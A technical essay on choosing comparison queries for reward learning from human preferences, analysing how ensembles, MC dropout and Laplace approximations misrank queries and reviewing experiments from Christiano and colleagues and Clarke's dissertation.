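Suppose a passenger cares about smooth braking and no feature measures it. If two trajectories match on all five features but differ in smoothness, every weight vector predicts that the passenger will choose either one with probability 0.5. The query therefore has zero information gain and is never worth asking, even though the passenger clearly prefers one trajectory. If the passenger did answer many such queries, the learner would treat the answers as noise. If smoothness happens to correlate with speed in other pairs, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong weight for speed. Sadigh acknowledges that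 a designer may have missed a feature, or that the true reward may not be linear, in which case learning may never converge to it.

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this in a driving task by adding a feature computed by a neural network trained on the comparisons themselves. The model predicted people's preferences better than one with only the hand-coded features. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also accounts for preferences that change over time by using several linear rewards, one for each mode of driving.

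The model of the person can fail in similar ways, and Bıyık and colleagues name its accuracy as the main limit of their approach. In their journal paper, they build the prior from demonstrations, which are trajectories that a person has steered, and then ask comparison questions. With one demonstration, 10 questions gave an alignment that took 30 questions to reach without it in the driving task, and 20 in the Fetch arm task. But in the Fetch task, three demonstrations worked worse than one. Good demonstrations are hard to give with a robot arm, and the researchers explain that adding poor ones concentrated the prior further from the true reward. Each update followed Bayes' rule but treated the demonstrations as more reliable than they were.

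In Sadigh's test with people, participants answered 10 questions each and then preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. Yet most of them ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limited features and the simulator.

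## How ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations can misrank queries

For neural reward models, an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation replaces the exact posterior. Each can predict preferences well and still rank the wrong query first in the pool. A reward with two parameters can show how this happens, because its exact posterior is easy to compute.

### A two-feature example

In this hypothetical example, the reward is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and each weight has a standard normal prior. In every comparison so far, the two options had the same $x_2$. About 660 such comparisons, each with a difference of 1 in $x_1$, would narrow the posterior for $w_1$ to about $1.5 \pm 0.1$. They contain no information about $w_2$, so its posterior is still the prior, $0 \pm 1$.

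The pool now holds two new queries. The options in query A differ by 1 in $x_1$ and match in $x_2$, and the options in query B differ by 1 in $x_2$ and match in $x_1$. The Bradley-Terry probability of preferring an option whose reward is higher by $r$ is $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$. The predicted preference on A is therefore $\sigma(w_1)$, with posterior mean 0.82 and standard deviation about 0.015. On B it is $\sigma(w_2)$, with posterior mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 0.21. This standard deviation, called the spread below, is the square root of the disagreement score.

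An answer to B would provide about 0.14 bits on average and an answer to A about 0.001 bits, so B ranks higher on both disagreement and information gain. If the person then prefers the option with the higher $x_2$, the posterior for $w_2$ moves from $0 \pm 1$ to $0.41 \pm 0.91$.

### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, researchers train several reward models from different random starting weights and treat the differences between their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik use five networks and, after each answer, retrain all five on every label collected so far, so 60 questions take 300 training runs. With language models, this would take a great deal of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods for reward models, includes two designs that need less. One trains several small reward heads on the fixed outputs of a single pretrained model. The other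 trains several LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust every layer of a shared model.

The problem arises in directions that the labels don't cover. When the model learns from a comparison, each weight changes in proportion to the difference between the options in the corresponding feature. In the example, that difference is always zero for $x_2$, so training leaves $w_2$ at its starting value. If training also penalises large weights, $w_2$ shrinks towards zero in every member. In either case, training doesn't widen the spread of $w_2$ across members to match the prior.

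Suppose the starting values of $w_2$ have a standard deviation of 0.01, and each ensemble member trains on its own bootstrap sample, a set of labels drawn with replacement from the originals. Some comparisons then appear several times in a member's data and others not at all, which makes the values of $w_1$ vary by about 0.1, as they do in the posterior. The ensemble's spread is 0.015 on A, which is correct, but 0.0025 on B, where the true spread is more than 80 times larger. The learner therefore asks A.

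Without bootstrapping, the learner would ask B, but only by luck. All members would minimise the same loss, which has a single minimum in $w_1$, so their spread on A would be close to zero and smaller than the leftover variation in $w_2$. Counting votes would also favour B, since some members start with $w_2$ slightly above zero and others slightly below. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses votes this way, scoring each query by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of members that favour the first option.

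In practice, some ensembles start with much more similar members than others. Shin and colleagues found that different random seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions for robot trajectories, although they had no near-exact posterior to compare the set with. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model share nearly all their starting weights and are more likely to end up too similar.

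Ensemble members can also differ in ways that don't affect predicted preferences. Adding 10 to every reward that a model gives doesn't change any of its predicted comparisons, so the labels can't rule it out. If two members are identical except that one adds 10 to every reward and the other subtracts 10, their rewards for a single text have a sample standard deviation of about 14, though they agree on every comparison. For this reason, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero. Measuring the spread in predicted preferences also avoids the problem, because the constants cancel.

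### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, which discourages units from relying too closely on one another. MC dropout also does this at prediction time. The researcher runs the same query through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the predictions as samples from a posterior. Only one network needs training, and if dropout applies only near the output, as in the version Shin and colleagues use, most of the computation doesn't need repeating.

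In the example, suppose we apply dropout at a rate of 0.1 to the two features, using the same mask for both options and dividing the surviving features by 0.9 to keep their averages unchanged. Suppose also that the trained $w_1$ is 1.5 and that a penalty on large weights has pushed $w_2$ close to zero. On A, nine passes in ten predict 0.84 and the tenth predicts 0.5, because the only feature that differs has been dropped. The spread is about 0.10, nearly seven times the correct value. On B, every pass predicts about 0.5, because dropping or rescaling a feature has little effect when its weight is near zero. The learner asks A because its predictions have the larger spread.

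The error has a simple form. With dropout rate $q$, a feature that differs by $d$ and has weight $w$ contributes a standard deviation of

$$|w\,d|\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

to the reward difference. At $q = 0.1$ this is one third of $|w\,d|$. The dropout spread therefore grows with the size of the learned weight, whereas the posterior's depends on how precisely the labels determine that weight. A large weight that the labels have pinned down gets a lot of uncertainty, and a weight that no label has touched gets almost none.

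More data doesn't fix this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating a dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The training objective averages over the data, so duplicates don't move its minimum, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. With a hundred times as many labels about $x_1$, the true spread on A would fall from 0.015 to about 0.0015, while the dropout spread would stay near 0.10.

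Osband and colleagues call their result somewhat contrived, and real datasets rarely consist of duplicates. They also note that some later methods tune the dropout rate to the data, which improves the approximation but doesn't guarantee how fast it improves. The example is also harsher than most real networks, because dropout normally acts on hidden units, each of which may depend on both features, so a query like B would usually have some spread. But that spread would still come from the masks and the trained weights, and there is no general reason for it to be largest where labels are missing.

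### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained model. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the total loss over the labels plus a penalty from the prior, so that minimising $\mathcal{L}$ gives the most probable parameters, $\hat\theta$. Near this minimum the slope is zero, and a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

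where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $\hat\theta$. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$, so this expansion turns it into a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. In directions where the loss curves sharply the Gaussian is narrow, and where the loss is flat only the prior limits its width.

This calculation is usually impractical for a whole network, for three reasons that Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) give in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. Computing $H$ takes a full pass over a dataset that grows with each round of questions. The size of $H$ grows with the square of the number of parameters, so for a model with 70 million parameters, like the one they fine-tune, it would have nearly five quadrillion entries. $H$ may also be indefinite, which would imply negative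 variances in some directions. They therefore apply the method only to the final layer, which has about 512 parameters, and keep the language model below it frozen.

The last-layer version is simple. Let $z$ be the vector of frozen features for a text or trajectory and $\theta^\top z$ its reward. For labelled comparison $i$, let $d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$ be the features of the preferred option minus those of the other. With a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight,

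$$H = \sum_i s_i\,d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad s_i = \sigma(\hat\theta^\top d_i)\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top d_i)\bigr)$$

and the standard deviation of a reward is

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

For a query, the difference $d$ between its two options replaces $z$. In the example, $\lambda = 1$. Each of the 660 comparisons adds about 0.15 to the first diagonal entry of $H$ and nothing to the second, so $H$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The reward difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ on A and $\sqrt{1/1} = 1$ on B. Sampling from this Gaussian gives spreads of 0.015 and 0.21 in predicted preference, so the learner correctly asks B.

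Approximating the posterior as a Gaussian causes little error here. After one answer in favour of the option with the higher $x_2$, the Laplace posterior for $w_2$ is $0.40 \pm 0.90$, while the true posterior is $0.41 \pm 0.91$. With fixed features, the loss has only one minimum, as in the robotics work on linear rewards. The Gaussian approximation can matter more in other problems, as it did on the cancer dataset that Houlsby and colleagues used.

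Frozen features are a more serious risk. If the pretrained network gives the same output for any value of $x_2$, then $d = 0$ for query B, its uncertainty is exactly zero, and the learner asks A. The linear reward failed in the same way when its designer left out a feature, but here a missing feature may be hard to notice because nobody chose the features by hand. A weak feature can be almost as bad as a missing one. If the network shrinks $x_2$ by a factor of 100, then $d = (0, 0.01)$ and the spread on B is 0.0025, the same as in the ensemble whose members started too close together. The last layer could compensate with a weight of 100, but a standard normal prior makes such a weight practically impossible. *RewardUQ* finds that methods with fixed features benefit greatly from a network already trained as a reward model.

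Shortcuts in the formulas cause further errors. The factor $s_i$ depends on the current $\hat\theta$, so each new answer changes every term in the sum. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping $s_i$, so that each answer only adds one term to $H$ and the others don't have to be recomputed. But $s_i$ is never above 0.25, so dropping it treats every label as at least four times as informative as it is. Rescaling all the terms equally can't correct this, because the error varies between pairs. A label counts four times as much as it should if the pair's predicted rewards are equal, and about 57 times as much if they differ by 4. Features that people have judged only in lopsided comparisons therefore look better understood than they are.

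A second shortcut is to compute the uncertainty of each option separately and add the two. Suppose both options have $x_2 = 5$. Each reward is then uncertain by about 5, almost entirely because of $w_2$, but the $x_2$ terms cancel in the comparison, so the answer gives no information about $w_2$. The confidence bounds on preferences in *RewardUQ* combine the highest plausible reward for one option with the lowest for the other, so they are too wide in cases like this. Cercola and colleagues avoid the error by using the variance of the predicted preference to find uncertain comparisons.

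### How a blind spot persists

A wrong ranking affects later rankings, because the learner collects labels only on the queries it selects. In the example, the ensemble leads the learner to ask A. The answer narrows the estimate of $w_1$ slightly and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. Queries like A stay ranked first until their spread falls below 0.0025, which takes about 23,000 more answers if the pool has an unlimited supply of them. B never reaches the top with dropout, because the spread on A stays near 0.10 however many answers arrive, or with frozen features that omit $x_2$, because the uncertainty on B is zero.

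The mistake won't show up in the labels the learner collects, because they all concern $x_1$, which the model predicts well. Its accuracy and calibration on those labels therefore look good. If one comparison in a hundred tests $x_2$, random selection would still include it once every hundred questions on average, so active selection can do worse than random.

This problem is less severe in most real pools because typical pairs differ in many features at once. Suppose the pool also contains pairs that differ by 1 in both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The faulty ensemble gives them about the same spread as A, so the learner would ask many of them, and each answer would also give information about $w_2$. A few such answers can repair a bootstrapped ensemble, because its members are then trained on different evidence about $x_2$ and start to disagree about its effect. Including some randomly chosen questions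 in every batch has a similar effect, but it can't help a model whose frozen features omit $x_2$.

Zhou and Biyik select queries this way in their experiments but don't isolate the effect of the feedback, so claims about how much it matters for real reward models still rest mostly on argument.

### Keeping an ensemble diverse

Bootstrapping is the oldest way to add diversity beyond random starting weights, but it only resamples data that people have already labelled, so if no original comparison tests $x_2$, no bootstrap sample will either. Osband and colleagues give a similar example from reinforcement learning. If an agent has only received rewards of zero, every bootstrap sample contains only zeros, and all ensemble members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited.

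Their remedy is to give each ensemble member its own prior. Member $k$ predicts the sum $f_k + p_k$, where $f_k$ is a trainable network and $p_k$ is a network with fixed random weights, and training adjusts $f_k$ so that the sum fits the data. Where there are labels, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$ and the members agree. Elsewhere, their predictions still differ because their random networks do.

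For linear regression with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact samples from the posterior. Let $X$ hold the inputs, with noise variance $v$ and prior variance $1/\lambda$, so that the posterior covariance is $H^{-1}$ with $H = X^\top X/v + \lambda I$. Each member adds fresh noise to the labels, draws an anchor $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and minimises the squared error plus a penalty on its distance from $\tilde\theta$. The covariance of the solutions is

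$$H^{-1}\Bigl(\underbrace{X^\top X/v}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{\lambda I}_{\text{anchors}}\Bigr)H^{-1} = H^{-1}$$

The label noise creates variation in the directions that the data cover, and the anchors create variation in the other directions. Omitting either one leaves out part of the posterior. The next table applies the calculation to the two-feature example, using regression with the same $H$ in place of comparisons.

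| Source of variation | Spread on A | Spread on B | Query asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise only | 0.015 | 0 | A |
| Anchors from the prior only | 0.0015 | 0.21 | B |
| Label noise and anchors from the prior | 0.015 | 0.21 | B |
| Label noise and anchors within 0.01 of each other | 0.015 | 0.0025 | A |

Many ensembles use a simpler form of anchoring. *RewardUQ* penalises each reward head for moving away from its own random starting weights. This stops the penalty from pulling all heads towards the same point, but it can only preserve their initial differences, as the last row of the table shows. Programmers usually choose starting weights to make training stable, so they may poorly describe what people could plausibly want.

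Separate random networks don't have to serve both purposes. In deep reinforcement learning, Osband and colleagues found that these networks worked significantly better than ensembles with no prior, and better than anchoring the weights. Their proof of exact sampling doesn't hold for neural networks or for comparisons in place of numerical labels, and their experiments tested exploration, not query selection. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the data instead. Its method combines the observations with a prior guess at what data might look like, and reduces to a form of the bootstrap as the weight on that guess goes to zero.

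Another approach restores the ensemble's diversity during training. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a simulated quadrotor to fly loops using 1,000 comparisons labelled by a hand-written reward function. Before each retraining, they tested every ensemble member on the newest labels and reset the worst one to random weights. They added this step last, after changing the loss to reflect the ensemble's uncertainty and adding a random bonus for flying where the members disagree. The table gives the average best reward over three runs, with standard deviations. The second task is a standard simulated walker.

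| Method | Quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| + uncertainty in the loss | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| + exploration bonus | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| + resetting the worst member | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the quadrotor, the exploration bonus lowered the reward from 281 to 154 and resetting then raised it to 382, so part of the gain may come from reversing that drop. On the walker, resetting made almost no difference. With three runs and standard deviations this large, even the quadrotor gain is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because resetting the worst member removes a bad model. Resetting a randomly chosen member would have been a useful control. Any extra diversity would also have changed the exploration bonus, so the gain may have little to do with which pairs the learner queried.

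Merk and colleagues also add a loss term that keeps the average standard deviation across members near 0.05, because the members' predictions can otherwise become identical. They compute this average on trajectories that already have labels, so the term doesn't make members disagree more where labels are missing. Like dropout, it also sets a target that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate.

### What long-run sampling showed about neural posteriors

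All these comparisons with a true posterior come from linear models. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) studied the posteriors of neural networks by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with more computation than would be practical in any application. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the parameters as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and uses the gradient of the posterior to simulate its motion. The particle travels a long way before the algorithm accepts or rejects its new position, so successive samples are much less alike than those from the Metropolis algorithm, which takes small random steps.

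Each step of the simulation needs the gradient over the whole dataset. For a 20-layer image classifier trained on about 41,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, one sample took 70,248 steps. The researchers ran three chains of 290 samples each on 512 specialised processors and discarded the first 50 samples of each chain. The full run took over 60 million passes through the data.

The posterior was clearly not a single Gaussian. In a two-dimensional slice through three samples from one chain, each sample appeared to lie in a separate peak. The researchers therefore expect Laplace and similar approximations to miss many good solutions. Even so, a standard test found little difference between the chains on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for the photographs and 98% for a set of film reviews. A single long chain also produced nearly the same variety of predictions as several chains.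 Some individual weights still differed between chains, so this reference is not quite exact.

On new data similar to the training data, the sampled posterior had higher accuracy and likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks. The ensemble's predictions differed noticeably from the sampled posterior's, but were closer to them than the predictions of standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues didn't use the samples to select queries, so their results show that an ensemble can be a reasonable approximation on familiar inputs, but not whether it would rank a pool of queries as the true posterior would.

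The near-exact posterior was the worst of the methods tested on unfamiliar inputs, which the researchers created by corrupting the test photographs, for instance with noise or blur. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, report that the posterior's accuracy on heavily pixelated images was 44%, against 69% for a single ordinarily trained network, although it had been more than five points better on clean images.

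The cause is the same as in the two-feature example. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, stored as zero. The weights on those pixels never affect a prediction, so the labels carry no information about them and their posterior equals their prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets them to zero. If noise then brightens the corners of a test image, the ordinary network's output doesn't change, but each posterior sample multiplies the corner values by random weights and passes the result to later layers. The same thing happens whenever inputs depend on each other linearly. For example, if two inputs always match, the labels determine only the sum of their weights.

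Many approximations that need less compute avoid this problem because they don't keep the full prior variation in those directions. An ensemble whose members all have $w_2$ near zero misses the uncertainty about query B, but it predicts better than the exact posterior if $x_2$ doesn't matter. For example, suppose a pair differs by 1 in $x_1$ and by 5 in $x_2$, and the person doesn't care about $x_2$. The ensemble gives the correct prediction of 0.82, while averaging over all values of $w_2$ under the exact posterior gives about 0.61. If the person did care about $x_2$, the ensemble could be confidently wrong.

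A posterior that predicts poorly on unfamiliar inputs may still select queries well, because selection only requires it to identify where it is uncertain. Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar test, using low confidence to detect images from other datasets. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On photographs of house numbers, the near-exact posterior scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85. On a dataset similar to the training images, both scored about 0.86. The near-exact posterior was therefore at least as good as the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, even though it classified corrupted images less accurately. A method built specifically for this task scored 0.99 on the house numbers.

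Even the exact posterior can lead to poor queries if the prior leaves too many things uncertain. If a pool contained 1,000 irrelevant features that no label had tested, a question about any of them would be as informative under this posterior as query B, and the learner could use all its queries finding out that none of those features matters.

Izmailov and colleagues addressed the problem with predictions by using a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This prior made the posterior more robust to corrupted images, whereas sharpening the posterior helped with some kinds of noise but hardly at all on average. To select queries with this prior, researchers would have to compute the low-variance directions from the whole pool. If they used only the labelled comparisons, in which $x_2$ never differs, the prior would give $w_2$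 almost no variance and the learner would again pass over query B.

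## Mixed results with neural reward models in Atari, CartPole and gridworlds

The two-feature example shows how an ensemble can rank the wrong query first, but not how often this happens in practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran an early test with neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents to play seven Atari games and control eight simulated robots without access to the true reward. The agents instead maximised a reward model trained on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long.

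To choose the comparisons, the researchers trained three reward models, each on its own bootstrap sample of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, predicted the person's preference with each model, and kept the pairs whose predictions varied most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) interprets this variance as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that prefer a given clip, and also uses that score. With three models, the score is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.22 for any split. If more than a tenth of the candidate pairs split the vote, the score doesn't determine which of those pairs to ask about.

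Christiano and colleagues then changed only this rule, replacing it with random selection. In another version they also replaced the three models with one, which helps separate the effects of choosing queries and averaging several models. Each version had 700 labels on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on the Atari games, all generated from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule a crude approximation and report that it impaired performance on some tasks. They present the results as learning curves, averaged over five runs for the robots and three for most Atari games. They don't name the impaired tasks in the text or estimate how much performance fell.

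Later researchers described these results differently. Gleave and Irving cite them as positive results for active learning. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, calls them mixed, with gains on some tasks, losses on others and no significant difference on the rest. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, went back to random selection for nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They explain that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved on random selection and had slowed updates to the reward model.

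Better query selection would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari agent cost about \$25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of labels would have saved about \$18 per game, minus the cost of training two extra reward models.

The timing of the questions mattered. When the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so even the best questions from an old pool of clips may not cover its current behaviour.

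### Seven possible causes

Clarke's Oxford master's dissertation lists seven possible reasons for the mixed results and tests them one at a time. Most of the tests use CartPole, a simple task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A program stands in for the person and always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. That reward is 0 at every step except −1 when the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track, so any two clips without a failure are tied. The dissertation measures performance by the number of labels collected before the agent reaches the standard score for solving the task.

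Clarke used an ensemble of five networks with different starting weights and independently drawn training batches. In each round, he ran the agent, drew ten times as many pairs as he needed, collected labels for the highest-scoring ones and trained the reward model on all the labels so far. He then trained a new agent from scratch, so that outdated rewards from earlier rounds couldn't explain a failure.

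Clarke's first attempt reproduced the disappointing result. Over 40 runs, information gain did not significantly improve on random selection, and the other acquisition functions he tried did no better. Results varied widely between runs, and a reward model trained on more labels sometimes produced a worse agent. He also dropped another standard task, Acrobot, after finding that some agents solved it with an untrained reward model. The number of labels needed to solve a task is therefore a noisy measure of how well the learner chose its questions.

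| Possible cause | Test | Runs per condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model not retrained from scratch | CartPole, with and without retraining | 20 | Retraining helped both information gain and random selection |
| Batches too large | CartPole, batches of 10 or 1 | 20 or 6 | Information gain did better with batches of 1 |
| Wrong acquisition function | CartPole, four functions | 20 | None significantly better than random |
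| Wrong uncertainty method | CartPole, ensemble or MC dropout | 20 | Neither significantly better than random |
| Poor uncertainty estimates | CartPole with duplicated queries | 20 | Information gain held up, random selection suffered |
| Task too easy | Gridworld without lava | 1 | Information gain did not beat random |
| Informative clips too rare | Gridworld with lava | 3 | Information gain and disagreement beat random |

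### Retraining and batch size

Christiano and colleagues initialised their reward models once and kept training them as labels arrived. Early labels therefore influenced the models more than recent ones, and the models could still be uncertain about a pair after a person had labelled it. In Atari, they limited this by training on only the latest 3,000 labels, which Clarke says has no clear theoretical justification. He instead reset the reward model after every batch of five labels.

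Retraining reduced the number of labels needed to solve CartPole with both information gain and random selection. If it had helped mainly by improving the uncertainty estimates, information gain should have outperformed random selection, which doesn't use them. The two performed similarly with and without retraining, so the benefit probably came from a better reward model.

The second cause of failure Clarke suspected was overlap between the questions in a large batch. The first batch in the 2017 experiments had 500 comparisons. Clarke cites *BatchBALD*, which found that information gain did worse than random selection on handwritten characters in batches of only five. In CartPole, he found that information gain needed fewer labels with batches of 1 than with batches of 10, and he considers this good evidence that large batches are one cause of failure.

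Redundant questions are a likely reason, but the change in batch size had other effects. Under the protocol Clarke describes, a batch of one means training a new agent after every label, so each question comes from more recent behaviour. It also means testing an agent ten times as often, which gives noisy agents more chances to reach the required score. Batches of 10 also round the label count up to a multiple of ten, which adds four or five labels on average. A random baseline at both batch sizes would have measured these side effects, since random selection doesn't become less redundant in smaller batches, but this experiment didn't include one.

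In most later experiments, Clarke asked one question at a time and retrained the reward model after each answer, but trained a new agent only after several answers. When he compared batch sizes again in a gridworld, information gain still did worse with batches of 10. This result makes redundancy a more convincing explanation, although it comes from only three runs.

### Four acquisition functions and two uncertainty methods

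Using retraining and single-question batches, Clarke compared four acquisition functions in CartPole: information gain, the standard deviation of the predicted preferences, the entropy of the average prediction, and variation ratios (one minus the average probability of the more likely answer). He also tested information gain with MC dropout instead of the ensemble, and random selection with and without an ensemble. None of the active methods differed significantly from random selection.

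These four functions amount to three different rules. When a query has two possible answers, the entropy of the average prediction and the variation ratio both peak when that average is 0.5, so both are uncertainty sampling and rank any pool of queries identically. The standard deviation ranks queries exactly as disagreement does.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that a learner should ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, meaning how much the answer is likely to improve later decisions. Clarke's CartPole experiments didn't test this suggestion, because none of his acquisition functions accounts for how the agent will use the reward. He found that replacing disagreement with another common rule didn't clearly reduce the number of queries needed, though with twenty noisy runs per method he could have missed a modest reduction.

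### Duplicated queries

If poor uncertainty estimates were to blame, the learner might keep selecting queries whose answers it already had. To test this, Clarke drew 50 pairs of clips in each round and added 50 copies of one pair, so 51 of the 100 queries in the pool were identical. The learner then selected five queries from this pool.

Random selection should do badly here because five random draws from this pool contain only about 3.4 different questions on average. A learner that lowers a pair's score after receiving its label can avoid the copies and choose five different questions. Over 20 runs, information gain needed about as many labels as in ordinary CartPole, while random selection did much worse. Clarke concludes that programming errors or badly chosen settings were unlikely to be severely impairing his method, and that information gain can work on comparisons without special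 changes.

However, the test is easy to pass, because the ensemble's members only have to agree about a pair they have all trained on. A simple rule against repeating queries would do just as well. Choosing a good query also requires comparing unlabelled pairs, and an ensemble could rank those badly while still avoiding every copy.

Overconfidence can even help an ensemble pass the test. Clarke reasons that a second answer to the same question provides no information, which is true when the answers come from a program that never makes mistakes. But the Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes, so under it a repeated question still provides some information, as when query A was asked twice in the earlier batch example. A learner with the exact posterior might therefore ask some duplicate questions, while an ensemble that becomes certain after one label would not.

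### Why the average information gain rose

Clarke also measured the average information gain across the pool in four trials of each version. It was 0.06 ± 0.01 in ordinary CartPole and 0.16 ± 0.02 with duplicates. He had expected the duplicates to lower the information gain, because they make much of the pool redundant. He took the rise as support for the idea that the estimates are poor when there are few labels, although they were good enough to beat random selection in the duplicated pool.

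But the copies are redundant only after the learner has asked about one of them. Until then, the score of that single pair makes up just over half of the average. Suppose the other 49 pairs have an average score of 0.06, as in ordinary CartPole, and the copied pair scores 0.26. The average across the pool is then

$$0.51 \times 0.26 + 0.49 \times 0.06 \approx 0.16$$

If the copied pair's score falls to zero once it has a label, the average drops to about 0.03. Accurate uncertainty estimates could produce either number. Clarke's figure is an average over all the questions in a trial.

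The copied pair's initial score is probably not the whole explanation. A learner should query an unusually high-scoring pair early. If it queried that pair first and the score fell to zero, the high score would count towards only one of the round's five measurements. To raise the round's average to 0.16, the pair would have needed a score of about 1.3, but the maximum for a two-way answer is 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. If Clarke chose the copied pairs at random, their scores should have been typical of the pool on average, so copying would leave the expected average unchanged before the pair was labelled and lower it afterwards.

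Several other explanations remain. The copied pair may have kept part of its score after being labelled, as the Bradley-Terry model allows. The other pairs may also have scored higher than in ordinary CartPole, because the two versions collected different labels and trained different agents. Or the ensemble's estimates may have been wrong, as Clarke suspects. Recording the copied pair's score before and after its label would have helped distinguish these explanations. Even then, the average alone wouldn't show whether the top-ranked queries were the right ones.

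### Easy tasks and early estimates

Clarke's preferred explanation for the CartPole results is that the task is too easy. The reward model needed only about 30 labels, and he points to a study of image classification in which information gain and random selection performed similarly until about the 50th label. He argues that uncertainty estimates are poor this early, so active selection can't be expected to help if the model has nearly finished learning before they improve.

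When a task needs few labels, active selection has little room to help, even with perfect uncertainty estimates. The experiments with linear rewards suggest it can still help some, since those rewards take only a few dozen answers to learn and active selection improved on that when the posterior was nearly exact. This fits Clarke's view that a small ensemble is less reliable than an exact posterior early on. But linear rewards and CartPole differ in many ways, and there is no particular reason to expect the figure of 50 labels for images to apply to comparisons.

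Clarke checked the explanation on another easy task, a four-by-four gridworld in which an agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 at a goal in another corner and 0 everywhere else. About 17% of the clips from a randomly moving agent contain this reward, so randomly chosen pairs often show the difference between success and failure. As he expected, information gain did not beat random selection, but he ran this experiment only once.

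The scores in that run are better evidence about the uncertainty estimates than the CartPole averages. Information gain was low for the first 10 labels, high from the 10th to the 30th, and low again after that. With an exact posterior, the information gain of a fixed query can't rise on average as labels accumulate. Let $y_1$ be the answer to an earlier question and $y_2$ the answer to a later one, and suppose that the two are independent once the reward function $\theta$ is known. Then

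$$I(\theta; y_2 \mid y_1) = H(y_2 \mid y_1) - H(y_2 \mid \theta) \le H(y_2) - H(y_2 \mid \theta) = I(\theta; y_2)$$

because knowing $y_1$ can't increase the average entropy of $y_2$. A low score that later rises therefore suggests that the early estimate was too low. One plausible cause is that networks with very few labels give nearly the same reward to every clip. Each of them then predicts a preference close to 0.5 for every pair, and they appear to agree even though they have learned almost nothing.

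This isn't proof either, because the inequality holds on average, and a surprising answer can make a particular query more informative. The inequality also assumes that the query stays the same, whereas Clarke drew new pairs from a newly trained agent in every round. If the agent's behaviour became more varied, the later pairs could have been more informative.

### Rare events in a gridworld with lava

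Clarke made the gridworld harder by placing a lava cell, with a reward of −1, close to the goal. He also shortened each clip to a single step. About 95% of the clips from a randomly moving agent then had zero reward, 4% showed it entering the lava and 1% showed it reaching the goal. If a learner pairs these clips at random, both clips have zero reward in about 90% of pairs, and only about 2% of pairs include a clip of the agent reaching the goal.

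Here both active methods, information gain and disagreement, needed fewer labels than random selection. Clarke takes this as good evidence that the ensemble's estimates were adequate for this task, but he tried only three random seeds, and the two gridworlds differ in clip length as well as in the lava.

Variation ratios did significantly worse than disagreement, which surprised Clarke. The large number of ties may explain this. Once the ensemble has learned that most steps earn no reward, every member predicts about 0.5 for a pair of such steps. As with query B in the earlier table, uncertainty sampling gives these pairs the highest possible score, while disagreement and information gain give them scores near zero. The program that labelled the clips made no random errors, but its many ties could hurt uncertainty sampling in the same way that random errors would.

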